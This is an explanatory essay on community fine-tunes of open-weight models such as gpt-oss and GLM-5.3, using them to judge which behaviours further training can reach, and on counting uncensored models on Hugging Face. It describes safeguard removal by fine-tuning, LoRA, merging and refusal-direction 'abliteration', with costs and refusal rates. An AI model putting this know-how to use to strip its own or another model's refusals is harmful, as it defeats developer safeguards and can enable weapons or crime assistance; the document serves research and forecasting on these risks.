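# Public fine-tunes of open-weight models as evidence about which behaviours further training can reach

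## Open-weight models and what the public changes in them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all publish open-weight language models, and developers commonly train such models to decline requests for help with weapons, crime or abuse. Outsiders train these models further, edit their weights directly or blend two models into one, and many post the results online. These public versions are called community fine-tunes, and those whose makers wanted them to refuse less are called uncensored models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at more than 6,500 in July 2026.

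OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of models released on August 5, 2025, is a well-documented case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company trained them to refuse a wide range of requests, including requests for illicit advice. It also warns that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or withdraw access. Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a modified version of the smaller model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), it would give instructions that the original refuses to give, including instructions for building a weapon.

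Morris mainly wanted to undo all of OpenAI's later training and get back a model that simply continues text, which is useful for studying what a model has memorised. This removed the refusals along with the step-by-step reasoning. Some refusals may remain, because the model sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot again when Morris laid out his input as a conversation with an assistant. He ran only short tests, and VentureBeat gives no refusal rate (the share of test requests that a model declines). The case is good evidence that further training can remove gpt-oss's refusals, but poor evidence of how thoroughly it does so.

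When gpt-oss came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, asked in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* whether anyone seriously expected the safety work to survive two days of the internet trying to remove it. His question can be read as a forecast that the safety work would be undone within two days. Morris's version doesn't confirm that deadline, because it shows only that the removal took less than two weeks. Two weeks is an upper limit, and someone else may have managed it sooner.

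A year later, the interval was shorter. On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a permissive licence, according to deeplearning.ai's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On August 31, within days of that release, a start-up in Palo Alto launched a version without most of the refusals. The start-up markets it for offensive security work and says it still will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*), so an "uncensored" model may still refuse some requests.

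GLM-5.3's refusals were weak to begin with, though. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, but if their results are even roughly right, GLM-5.3 had weaker refusals to remove than gpt-oss did, so the speed of their removal is less informative.

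In late 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, rates that June 2026 model about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Developers cannot patch the safeguards on these models after release, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

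### Weights, training stages and refusals

A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. It puts the tokens so far through a long, fixed series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by. If θ is the full set of weights, the model is a function p(next token | text so far; θ). The code that evaluates this function is short and public, so anyone who has θ has the model. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. The smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion weights, stored in a 12.8 GiB file, and runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

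Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The training algorithm runs the model over existing text, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and shifts each weight slightly to raise that probability. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, and the larger one took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. Casper and colleagues note that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, because both are plausible continuations.

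Instruction training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* lists both stages. Safety training uses the same methods with different content, so a refusal earns the high score when a request is dangerous. It can overlap with the rest of the process, although most accounts tend to put it last. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse in the same broad phase as it taught the models to reason and use tools.

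A refusal is a reply that declines a request, and compliance is a reply that attempts what the user asked, even if the attempt is poor. Safety training makes words such as "I'm sorry, but" very probable after certain kinds of request by adjusting the same weights that hold everything else, not by adding a separate component to the file. The knowledge from pretraining is mostly still there. Companies that serve closed models add protections outside the weights, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and can close a customer's account. Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the filters off.

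### What further changes do to a model

Fine-tuning applies the training algorithm already described to finished weights, using much less data. Developers use it to add refusals, and outsiders can use it with different examples to remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make removing them harder. It is not very hard at present. Morris trained for four days on eight processors, or 768 processor-hours. That is less than 0.4% of the more than 210,000 processor-hours used to train the original model, on slightly older chips.

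Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, reduce the resources fine-tuning needs by restricting what it can change. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights. Suppose one such table, W, has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B with 4,000 rows and 10 columns and A with 10 rows and 4,000 columns. The altered model uses W + BA. The product BA is as big as W, but B and A together contain only 80,000 numbers, 0.5% as many as W. People can share the thin tables as a small separate file or add them into W permanently, as Morris did. He trained about 60 million numbers, 0.3% of the model's total, reasoning that a small change would be enough if the pretrained knowledge was still in place. This training conspicuously changed the model's behaviour. Morris claims only that his model's output resembles a base model's, "with some error",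 not that he recovered OpenAI's original base weights.

Merging needs no training. A person can average two models with the same layout weight by weight, using θ_new = (1 − a)·θ₁ + a·θ₂, where a is the second model's share. There are more elaborate methods, and merging works best when both models descend from the same original. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes people merging models that have lost their safeguards with other models to make more capable ones. A merged model that does not refuse may have inherited this entirely from one parent, so it would be a mistake to count parent and child as separate successes.

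Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits each, the 116.8 billion weights of the larger gpt-oss model would take up about 234 GB. OpenAI rounded most of them to 4.25 bits, which shrank the file to about 65 GB, small enough for a single high-end processor. Hobbyists quantise other models to fit them on home computers. Rounding usually reduces accuracy slightly, and its purpose is not to alter refusals. But it changes nearly every weight it is applied to, so anyone comparing an uncensored model with its original should run both at the same precision.

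Unlearning is training, normally done by the developer, that is meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. A typical method trains the model to do badly on texts about the unwanted subject while keeping its performance steady on everything else. Successful unlearning should remove the knowledge, whereas a model that refuses a request still has the knowledge but withholds it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since it may only be hard to get out. Casper and colleagues judge that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. Developers can also keep the material out from the start, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data for gpt-oss.

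### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Jailbreaking means using a carefully worded prompt to get an answer that a model would otherwise refuse to give. The user may set up a role-play, switch language or, in one of NPR's examples, phrase the request as a poem. This doesn't change the weights, so the next user who asks plainly still gets a refusal. Jailbreaks also work on closed models until the provider notices and patches the gap. A change to the weights applies to every prompt, requires no skill from the user, and is kept when the file is copied. A model that resists jailbreaking may still be changed through its weights. Morris turned to the weights of gpt-oss only after prompts had failed.

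Jailbreaks and modified models give a forecaster different evidence. A jailbreak shows that the released model already produces the behaviour for some input. To learn what training changed, a tester has to give the same plain requests to the original and modified versions. Sokhansanj did roughly this with 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The figure for unmodified models matters because, without it, a tester would credit the modification with compliance that was already there.

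Such percentages apply only to the set of requests used to measure them. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The maker of a different uncensored GLM-5.3 claims that it still refuses 7.5%. Both the edits and the tests differ, so nobody can tell from these numbers which version has less of its safety training left.

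### Evidence without a new training run

The direct way to judge whether outsiders could strip the refusals from next year's open-weight model, or restore knowledge that its developer tried to remove, is to try it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, measured the result and kept those versions private. Few others have OpenAI's training software and staff. Experimenters who succeed also have to prevent a leak, because they have created the kind of harmful model they were worried about.

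Public models offer a way round this, because other people have already done the training for reasons of their own. If a community fine-tune shows a behaviour, the behaviour is reachable from the original, meaning that some procedure of a stated kind produces it within a stated budget. Whatever the maker spent is an upper bound on the minimum cost. The evidence comes in three kinds:

- fine-tunes that remove refusal, which show how much further training it takes
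- refusal-direction ablation, or "abliteration", which edits the weights so that the model can no longer write the internal signal that goes with refusing
- relearning, in which further training brings back knowledge that a developer had tried to remove

Public fine-tunes are spread unevenly across methods and behaviours. Abliterated models now outnumber those that lost their guardrails by other methods on Hugging Face, according to research that NPR cites from NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium. The makers' motives include security testing, research, pornography and irritation at needless refusals, all of which give people a reason to publish models that comply. Far fewer people have a reason to publish a model that has become, for example, better at deceiving its user, so the lack of a public example is much weaker evidence that further training can't reach that behaviour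 than it would be for refusals.

A model that complies with a harmful request may still do the task badly. OpenAI found that even its deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b stayed below its "High" capability level in both biology and cybersecurity. A forecast that "outsiders will make this model dangerous" could therefore be right about refusals but wrong about capability, even when both are judged from the same weights.

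## Stating a forecast that public models can test

Nobody could score the forecast "The safeguards on the next open-weight model won't last." It has no deadline, and readers will disagree about whether one harmful answer counts as failure or the model must never refuse and still work well. It also sets no limit on effort, so it is true of every model if, as Casper and colleagues hold, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. An outsider with unlimited resources could even overwrite all the weights with those of a different model that never learned to refuse.

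### Reachability and minimum cost

A forecaster who calls a behaviour reachable needs to fix four things:

- a starting model, θ, down to the exact release
- a behaviour, in the form of a test that gives each model a score, with a pass mark δ
- a class of procedures, K, such as "fine-tuning" or "weight editing without training"
- a budget, b, in a stated unit such as dollars, processor-hours or training examples

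The behaviour is reachable from θ if at least one procedure in K costs no more than b and turns θ into a model that scores δ or higher. For the removal of refusals, the score could be the share of a fixed list of requests that the model doesn't refuse, with a pass mark of 90%. The minimum cost, C, is the cost of the cheapest procedure that reaches the pass mark:

C = min { cost(k) : k is in K and score(k(θ)) ≥ δ }

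Here k(θ) is the model that procedure k produces. The behaviour is reachable exactly when C ≤ b. If no procedure in K produces the behaviour, C is infinite.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use a similar definition. They measure difficulty by the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model's weights. They found that programs of about 151 kilobytes could adapt open-weight models to perform strongly on some tasks. However, this measure leaves out the work of finding the program, and the search for even a very small file might take a month of processor time. A forecast about what outsiders can do therefore needs a budget in money, time or data, and a rule on whether failed runs count towards it.

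Vergara-Browne and colleagues also point out that no algorithm can compute their minimum. People can only find a program that works and measure it, which gives an upper bound. The same reasoning applies to community fine-tunes. Suppose a public model passes the test and its maker used a procedure in K that required resources c. C is the minimum required by any procedure in K that produces a passing model, so C ≤ c. This argument needs a test result, but no assumption about the maker's skill or motives. Morris's 768 processor-hours on the smaller gpt-oss model look like an upper bound, but without a refusal rate it isn't clear which pass mark the resulting model met.

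A success still counts if the forecaster later raises the budget, lowers the pass mark or admits more procedures, but it may not count if the test changes. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited the weights of older and newer models to remove refusals, then compared how often the models still refused. On 200 requests for malicious code, the edited version of Google's newer Gemma model refused 49 percentage points more often than its edited predecessor, averaged over three editing methods, but on 772 requests from public test sets it refused 7 points less often. A forecast that said only "the newer Gemma will be harder to uncensor" could have been judged right or wrong depending on which requests were chosen afterwards.

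### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

One verified success proves that further training can reach a behaviour, with no need for random assignment. This holds even if the makers picked the easiest models, tried fifty times and published only their best result, because the published model still shows the behaviour.

Verifying a forecast against public models can go wrong. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared edited community models with their originals and found two faults in the materials. Different software had compressed the two models in a pilot pair, and a clean comparison overturned the pilot's main finding. One community model came with an outdated chat template (the layout that wraps a user's message before the model reads it), which silently garbled the prompts. A tester therefore has to confirm which original a model came from and run both models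 under the same conditions. If somebody tests a thousand models on a short list of requests, the best score will be partly luck, so the tester should try the top-scoring model on a new list before counting it as a success.

If a forecast says that a behaviour can be trained for less than $1,000, one documented success at $300 confirms it. No number of more expensive successes can refute it, because somebody may find a cheaper way. Careful laboratory work can't rule out a better method either. Young gave every editing method the same budget of 100 search trials, and the best version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B still refused 14.0% of harmful requests. A version that someone else had already published refused 1.4%. Four of the eight community models in the study refused less often than Young's best edit of the same original model.

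Separate public fine-tunes don't show that one model is harder to change than another, because each gives only an upper bound on the minimum cost of changing its model. If one person uncensors model A for $50 and another uncensors model B for $500, B's minimum cost could still be $5. A fair comparison applies the same procedures, budget and test to both models, which hobbyists working separately have no reason to do.

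Young compared the Allen Institute's Olmo-3.1-32B with its predecessor, and the result depended on the editing method. After one kind of edit, Olmo-3.1 refused 65.0% of harmful requests and its predecessor only 3.6%. After another kind, Olmo-3.1 refused 10.8% and its predecessor 13.3%. Young ran each of these edits once, and repeat runs on smaller models typically differed by several points, so the second gap may be noise, but the first is much too large for that. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that Olmo-3.1 is more resistant to the first kind of edit, but not that it is more resistant to the second.

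The claim that a behaviour is out of reach covers every procedure in K within the budget, including those nobody has tried, so a lack of public examples can't establish it. Young's edit cut the older OLMo model's refusal rate from 83.2% to 3.6%, even though that model had no public uncensored version. People may not have wanted one, or someone may have made one and kept it private or published it under a name that a search would miss.

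A recorded failure is better evidence than no recorded result, but only about the method that failed. One of Young's edits left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of harmful requests, up from 89.3%, while another reduced refusals to 0.6%.

### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Suppose that 20 competent people independently try to make a model pass a test, within the same budget, and all fail. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the chance of 20 failures in a row was (1 − p)^20. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that run of failures would have had only a 5% chance:

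(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The 20 failures still allow a success chance of about 14% per attempt. If that were the true figure, ten more attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success, and twenty more would have a 95% chance. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 failures. Even 1% isn't very reassuring for a popular model that hundreds of people will try to change, since anyone who succeeds can share the result.

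Independence matters as much as the number of attempts. If all 20 people followed the same faulty recipe, they made something closer to one attempt, and one failure gives an upper bound of 95%. Competence also matters, because a failure caused by a software bug isn't evidence about the model. The bound also covers only attempts like those already made. Casper and colleagues report that developers of tamper-resistant training often describe models that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. A step can use more than one example, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but other researchers evidently attack a defence more effectively than its designers do.

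The public record can prove that a success exists, but it gives almost no idea of the success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts there have been. People publish models that work and usually delete those that don't. Five public successes could mean a success rate of 100% if there were five attempts, or 1% if there were five hundred. Developers rarely report their own attempts. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release. Even the successes are hard to count, because many public entries are copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face entries linked to the removal of safeguards, but 8,164 of them were compressed copies.

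### Why uncensored models are not a natural experiment

Thousands of people changed models without any researcher arranging it, but that alone may not make this a natural experiment. The term has no settled meaning, though researchers who use it generally care about how some units received a treatment and others didn't. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, quotes a widely used definition by the political scientist Thad Dunning, under which the researcher must make "a credible claim" that the assignment was "as if" random. Dunning's *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* devotes a chapter to judging how plausible such claims are.

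The UK Medical Research Council's 2012 guidance, *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions*, by Craig, Cooper and colleagues, gives a good example. Researchers were already tracking the mental health of children in part of the United States when a casino opened on an American Indian reservation there and began paying a share of its profits to every Indian family. Among children whose families left poverty, psychiatric symptoms fell to about the level found in children who had never been poor. The payments didn't depend on any family trait that might also have improved the children's health, so the income itself was the likely cause.

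Uncensored models are nearly the opposite of this. Their makers wanted fewer refusals, chose original models they expected to change successfully, often adjusted the procedure until it worked, and then decided whether to publish. Each of these choices depends on the result researchers want to measure, so assignment is far from random. Titiunik's definition is less strict about randomness, but it still requires an external event that the units don't directly control, and no such event decides which models lose their refusals.

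The council's newer framework is more permissive. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) treat "as-if randomised" assignment as one end of a spectrum. They accept any event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. Uncensored models arguably fit that definition. But under the framework the groups should also be otherwise similar, and the models people choose to uncensor probably differ from the rest in popularity, size and ease of modification. Models that lost refusals as a side effect of training for something else come closer to a natural experiment.

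Models have one advantage over families because they can be copied. In the notation Titiunik uses, a treatment's effect on a unit is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. A family either receives casino money or doesn't, so researchers observe only one of these outcomes and need a comparison group to estimate the other. With a community fine-tune, a tester can run the modified model to get Y(1) and the original to get Y(0). If the file really came from that original, the difference is the effect of whatever the maker did. The lack of random assignment starts to matter when someone compares different originals or methods, or generalises from published models to all attempts.

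### Suppressed and absent behaviours

A model may fail a test because it has learned not to do a task it can do, or because it never learned how. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can look identical before any further training. They expect the amount of training needed to differ, because a suppressed capability may take very little data and computing to bring out, while an absent one has to be taught.

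Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formula that helps to explain this. It applies to reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p(x) be the starting model's probability of giving reply x, q(x) the probability after ideal training, R(x) the reward for the reply and β the strength of the penalty. For two replies, x and y:

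ln[q(x)/q(y)] = ln[p(x)/p(y)] + [R(x) − R(y)]/β

Suppose a model complies with a request once in 10,000 tries and otherwise refuses. The first term on the right is then about −9.2, so compliance becomes the more likely reply once the reward gap divided by β exceeds 9.2. Training can achieve this because the algorithm can reward the occasional compliant reply. Now suppose a correct answer depends on 200 facts that the model doesn't know, and it has an independent one-in-ten chance of guessing each. The probability of a correct answer is 10^−200. The formula still gives a finite threshold, about 460, but in practice the model will never produce the answer, so there is nothing to reward. Somebody has to supply the facts, for instance in training examples.

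When further training reveals a suppressed behaviour, the released model already had the capability, and unlocking it takes at most as much training as was used. Other people can probably repeat the result without specialist data. When training teaches an absent behaviour, the result owes much to the data, and a different original model might have learned the behaviour just as well. Keeping that data scarce could then matter more than protecting the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern when developers filter training data. Removing an entire scientific field can produce a fairly durable safeguard, but removing examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, does not.

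Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure the difference. They add up, over the course of training, how much worse the model predicts each new example than the finished model predicts fresh ones. The total, in bits, estimates how much usable information training put into the weights. Suppose two models both start with an error of 1 bit per example and finish at 0.1. If one improves abruptly after 10 examples, its total is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its excess error averages 0.45 bits, so its total is 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first pattern looks like unlocking and the second like teaching. The calculation needs a record of the error throughout training, which downloaded weights don't contain, so for most public fine-tunes the size and content of the training data have to serve as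 a rougher guide.

### One forecast, rewritten

The forecast that safeguards "won't last" could become the following, where M is the next model and the numbers are only illustrative:

> Within 30 days of the release of M's weights, someone will publish a model made from M for no more than $1,000, by fine-tuning or weight editing, that refuses at most 10% of a fixed list of 500 harmful requests. The new model will score no more than 5 percentage points below M on a named test of general ability. If M itself refuses fewer than 80% of the requests, the forecast is void.

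The last sentence covers models like GLM-5.3, whose refusals were weak from the start. The ability test excludes models that stop refusing because they can no longer write sensible replies. Before the release, somebody should settle the list of requests, the method for labelling refusals, and a rule for makers who don't report their costs.

The pass mark also needs a rule about sampling error. A model that refuses 40 of the 500 requests has an observed rate of 8%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 11%. The model passes if the 10% limit applies to the observed rate but fails if the limit applies to the top of the interval. Either rule is reasonable, as long as the forecaster chooses it beforehand.

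This version predicts that someone will publish a qualifying model within 30 days. If nobody does, the forecast is wrong, but the behaviour may still be reachable from M for $1,000, because perhaps nobody tried. A forecaster interested in both publication and reachability should give each its own probability. The probability of reachability must be at least as high as that of publication, because a qualifying publication would prove that the behaviour is reachable.

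## Finding the modified models and counting each one once

To score a forecast that someone will publish a qualifying version of model M, an evaluator has to find the published versions. To estimate how often a method succeeds, the evaluator also has to avoid counting the same model more than once. Both are hard on Hugging Face. Each entry there is a repository, a folder that usually holds one model's files and a description called a model card. Uploaders choose the name and decide how much to write on the card, and most entries for uncensored models are repackaged copies of other people's work.

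### Searching and removing false hits

Searches for modified models usually start with keywords. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for 18 terms. Some terms, such as "uncensored", are fairly reliable. "Roleplay" is doubtful, because a model trained to play fictional characters may refuse just as often as the original model. "Jailbreak" and "unsafe" could also match models built to detect jailbreaks or unsafe content. Sokhansanj stored the results for each term separately, so others can redo the count without the doubtful terms.

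The next step is to remove the false hits. Sokhansanj's rules excluded image generators, speech systems and text classifiers, and kept anything ambiguous. The rules check whether an entry is a text-generating model, but not whether anyone removed its refusals, so a role-play model with its refusals intact would stay in the count.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by 10a Labs, used a stricter filter. The team searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific makers, which produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted these into first-hand uncensored models, compressed copies, merges, harmful datasets and false hits. It rejected 5,367 (30%), which gives some idea of how much irrelevant material a word search collects. But nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, so the error rate among the 12,360 it kept is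 unknown. Checking a few hundred random kept and rejected entries by hand would have provided an estimate.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked at how models are related. A model card may not mention safety at all but may list a training dataset full of harmful text, or name an uncensored model as the parent. The researchers drew a graph of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, with a link wherever one was made from another. They turned each description into a list of numbers, h, and trained a classifier that combines the descriptions of an entry's neighbours:

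h′_v = Σ_u α_vu · W · h_u

Here v is the entry being classified, u runs over its neighbours, W is a table of learned weights, and α_vu is the learned importance of neighbour u. A final step converts h′_v into a probability that the model is uncensored.

On 2,436 models that the team had already labelled, this method was right 98.9% of the time, against 74.2% for keyword matching. But the labels came from model descriptions, so the test mostly measures how well the classifier recovers what makers claim. To check behaviour, Lin and colleagues drew 48 models at random, 12 for each of four ways of making them, and ran these along with the models they were made from. All 84 that the classifier had called uncensored turned out to be so. Only the 48 were drawn at random, and by the arithmetic used earlier for failed attempts, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

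One way to estimate how many models a search missed is to run a second, different search and look at the overlap, as ecologists do when they count animals. If one search finds 2,000 models, another finds 1,500 and 1,000 appear in both, the estimated total is 2,000 × 1,500 / 1,000 = 3,000. The two searches found 2,500 between them, so they missed about 500. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but a clearly labelled model is easy to find by any method, so the true number missed is probably higher.

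### Three censuses that counted different things

| Census | Data up to | Method | Entries | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Graph-based classifier | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Keywords, then a filter by model type | 8,608 | Not separated |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | March 2026 | Keywords and known makers, then sorting by GPT-5 | 12,360 | 8,164 |

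The later of the first two totals is a quarter lower than the other, which was taken ten weeks before. Different definitions explain at least part of the gap. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral. This definition is sensible for a study of cybercrime, because a criminal doesn't care whether a safeguard was removed or never existed. But it is wrong for a forecast about further training, because a model that never refused provides no evidence that training can remove refusals.

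10a Labs counted only models whose safety behaviour somebody had deliberately changed, and separated them from copies. Its census is therefore the best starting point of the three for questions about reachability, although the sorting has not been checked. It contains 3,471 first-hand models, 547 merges and 178 datasets, besides the compressed copies.

### How much information the copies add

The first-hand models and their compressed copies add up to 11,635 entries, or 3.35 for every first-hand model. If all the entries in a group behave identically, testing the second and third reveals nothing that the first did not. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this:

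effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of entries, m is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With n = 11,635, m = 3.35 and ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 3,471.

Copies seem to behave much like their sources. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models complied with 68.1% of harmful requests on average, and their source models with 71.9%. Because the tests covered only 12 compressed models, this small gap may be noise or a real effect of rounding the weights, but either way ρ is probably close to 1.

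If an evaluator tests all 11,635 entries and half pass, treating the entries as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The correct margin, based on 3,471 models, is about 1.7 points.

Copying also biases the average, because people copy some models much more than others. One maker in the 10a Labs census published 192 of the first-hand models, or 5.5%. Other people made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of them, so that maker's work accounts for about 17% of the 11,635 entries. If those models refuse unusually rarely, an average over all entries will overstate how effective uncensoring usually is. The remedy is to test one entry per first-hand model, preferably the maker's own upload, or to weight each entry by one divided by the size of its group.

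Even the 3,471 first-hand models are not all independent evidence, because 22 makers produced 31% of them, an average of 49 each. Nobody has measured how similar one maker's results are, but if their correlation is 0.2, the same formula gives those 1,076 models an effective sample size of about 100. Shared tools also make the models less independent. In early 2026, people used a single automated program to make 54% of new first-hand models. Lin and colleagues found 180 abliterated models whose cards cited the script used to make them, and those cards cited only six different scripts. They also found 87 models trained on the same dataset.

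These corrections matter for rates and averages, but not for reachability, which needs only one verified success.

### Makers and repackagers

Different people usually remove the refusals and repackage the modified models. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 makers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed. About 61% of makers published a single uncensored model. Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them for 36%. That account takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated conversion service.

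The distinction weakens an inference that Sokhansanj drew from download counts. The top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads (the article's abstract mistakenly says the top 5% of accounts), and Sokhansanj took such concentration as a sign that making reliable uncensored models requires expertise and resources. But the account with the most entries in that census (18.5%) is the same conversion service that leads the later list of redistributors, so the concentration partly reflects skill at packaging models. That concentration is weak evidence that removing refusals is difficult, and the fact that hundreds of people made one model each suggests that it is not.

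One-off makers are valuable because their attempts are more likely to be independent. An evaluator would learn more about how well ordinary attempts work from 200 models by 200 makers than from 200 models by a handful of prolific accounts. The sample from 200 makers would still include only attempts that people chose to publish.

### Tracing a model to its original

A model card often names the parent model, but the parent may itself be modified. An evaluator has to trace the chain back to a developer's release, noting each change along the way. Merges have several parents, and the evaluator has to trace each one separately.

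Sokhansanj assigned models to families mainly from names, tags and configuration files, which is enough to show that Llama and Qwen models are popular targets but not to identify the exact release. Names can mislead even about the family. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on text from its own R1 model. An uncensored version of it should be compared with DeepSeek's release, because a comparison with Alibaba's Qwen would attribute DeepSeek's changes to whoever uncensored the model.

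When the parent model is missing from the model card or the stated one is unconvincing, an evaluator can check the weights. Matching checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) identify exact copies. A lightly modified model has the same layout as its original and mostly very similar numbers, so the evaluator can compare it with each plausible parent. This comparison works less well after heavy training or merging, and it has to allow for compression, but it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the maker's description.

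10a Labs couldn't identify the origin of 6.3% of its entries, mostly copied models with invented names and no stated parent. Information about how the models were modified was missing more often. Of the 3,471 first-hand models, 21% had no sign of the technique in their descriptions, and another 17% were identifiable only as abliterated, with no indication of the tool. Together, these two groups contain about 1,300 models. In the earlier census, Lin and colleagues classed 1,620 models as made by training, but there too the kind of training was often missing, and was stated for only 562.

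The undocumented models probably aren't a random selection, so leaving them out could skew the results. An automated tool can label its output in a standard way, while somebody experimenting by hand may write nothing. A comparison of methods would then overrepresent the automated ones. When some models don't list their technique, an evaluator can at least report a range. If 40% of models are labelled as abliterated and 21% have no label, the true share is between 40% and 61%, assuming the existing labels are right.

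A useful record for each modified model includes the exact original model, any intermediate parents, the maker, the upload date, the numerical precision, the technique, the training data and any stated cost. It should also show whether each item came from the maker, a guess based on the name or a direct check. Blank entries are better than guesses, especially for cost, because an underestimate could make an upper bound on the minimum cost too low.

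### What download counts measure

Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository, which may hold several versions of a model. The site publishes no figures for individual users, so 10,000 downloads could come from 10,000 people or from far fewer. For example, someone who starts a new cloud computer every day may download the same files each time. One person can also download a model once and share it with others. Download figures weren't available for 837 of the 8,608 entries in Sokhansanj's census.

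The remaining entries had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Many uncensored models attract little interest, so a large number of entries doesn't imply wide use.

Totals also depend on which models a census includes. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all. Roughly 40% of these are downloads of seven models released by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. These are the developers' own models, so their downloads do not measure demand for removing safeguards.

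Studies disagree about how widely compressed models are used. Sokhansanj found that entries labelled as quantised made up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that people mostly use other versions. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, a separate service that distributes compressed models, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from Ollama, so they could easily miss much of the use of compressed models. But mentions in documentation aren't a count of users either, so neither study settles the question.

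A download count also doesn't show whether a model refuses less than its original. It can help an evaluator decide what to test first, and it is some evidence of demand. Finding no uncensored version after a thorough search is more informative when the original is very popular than when it is obscure.

### Platform counts and rules in 2026

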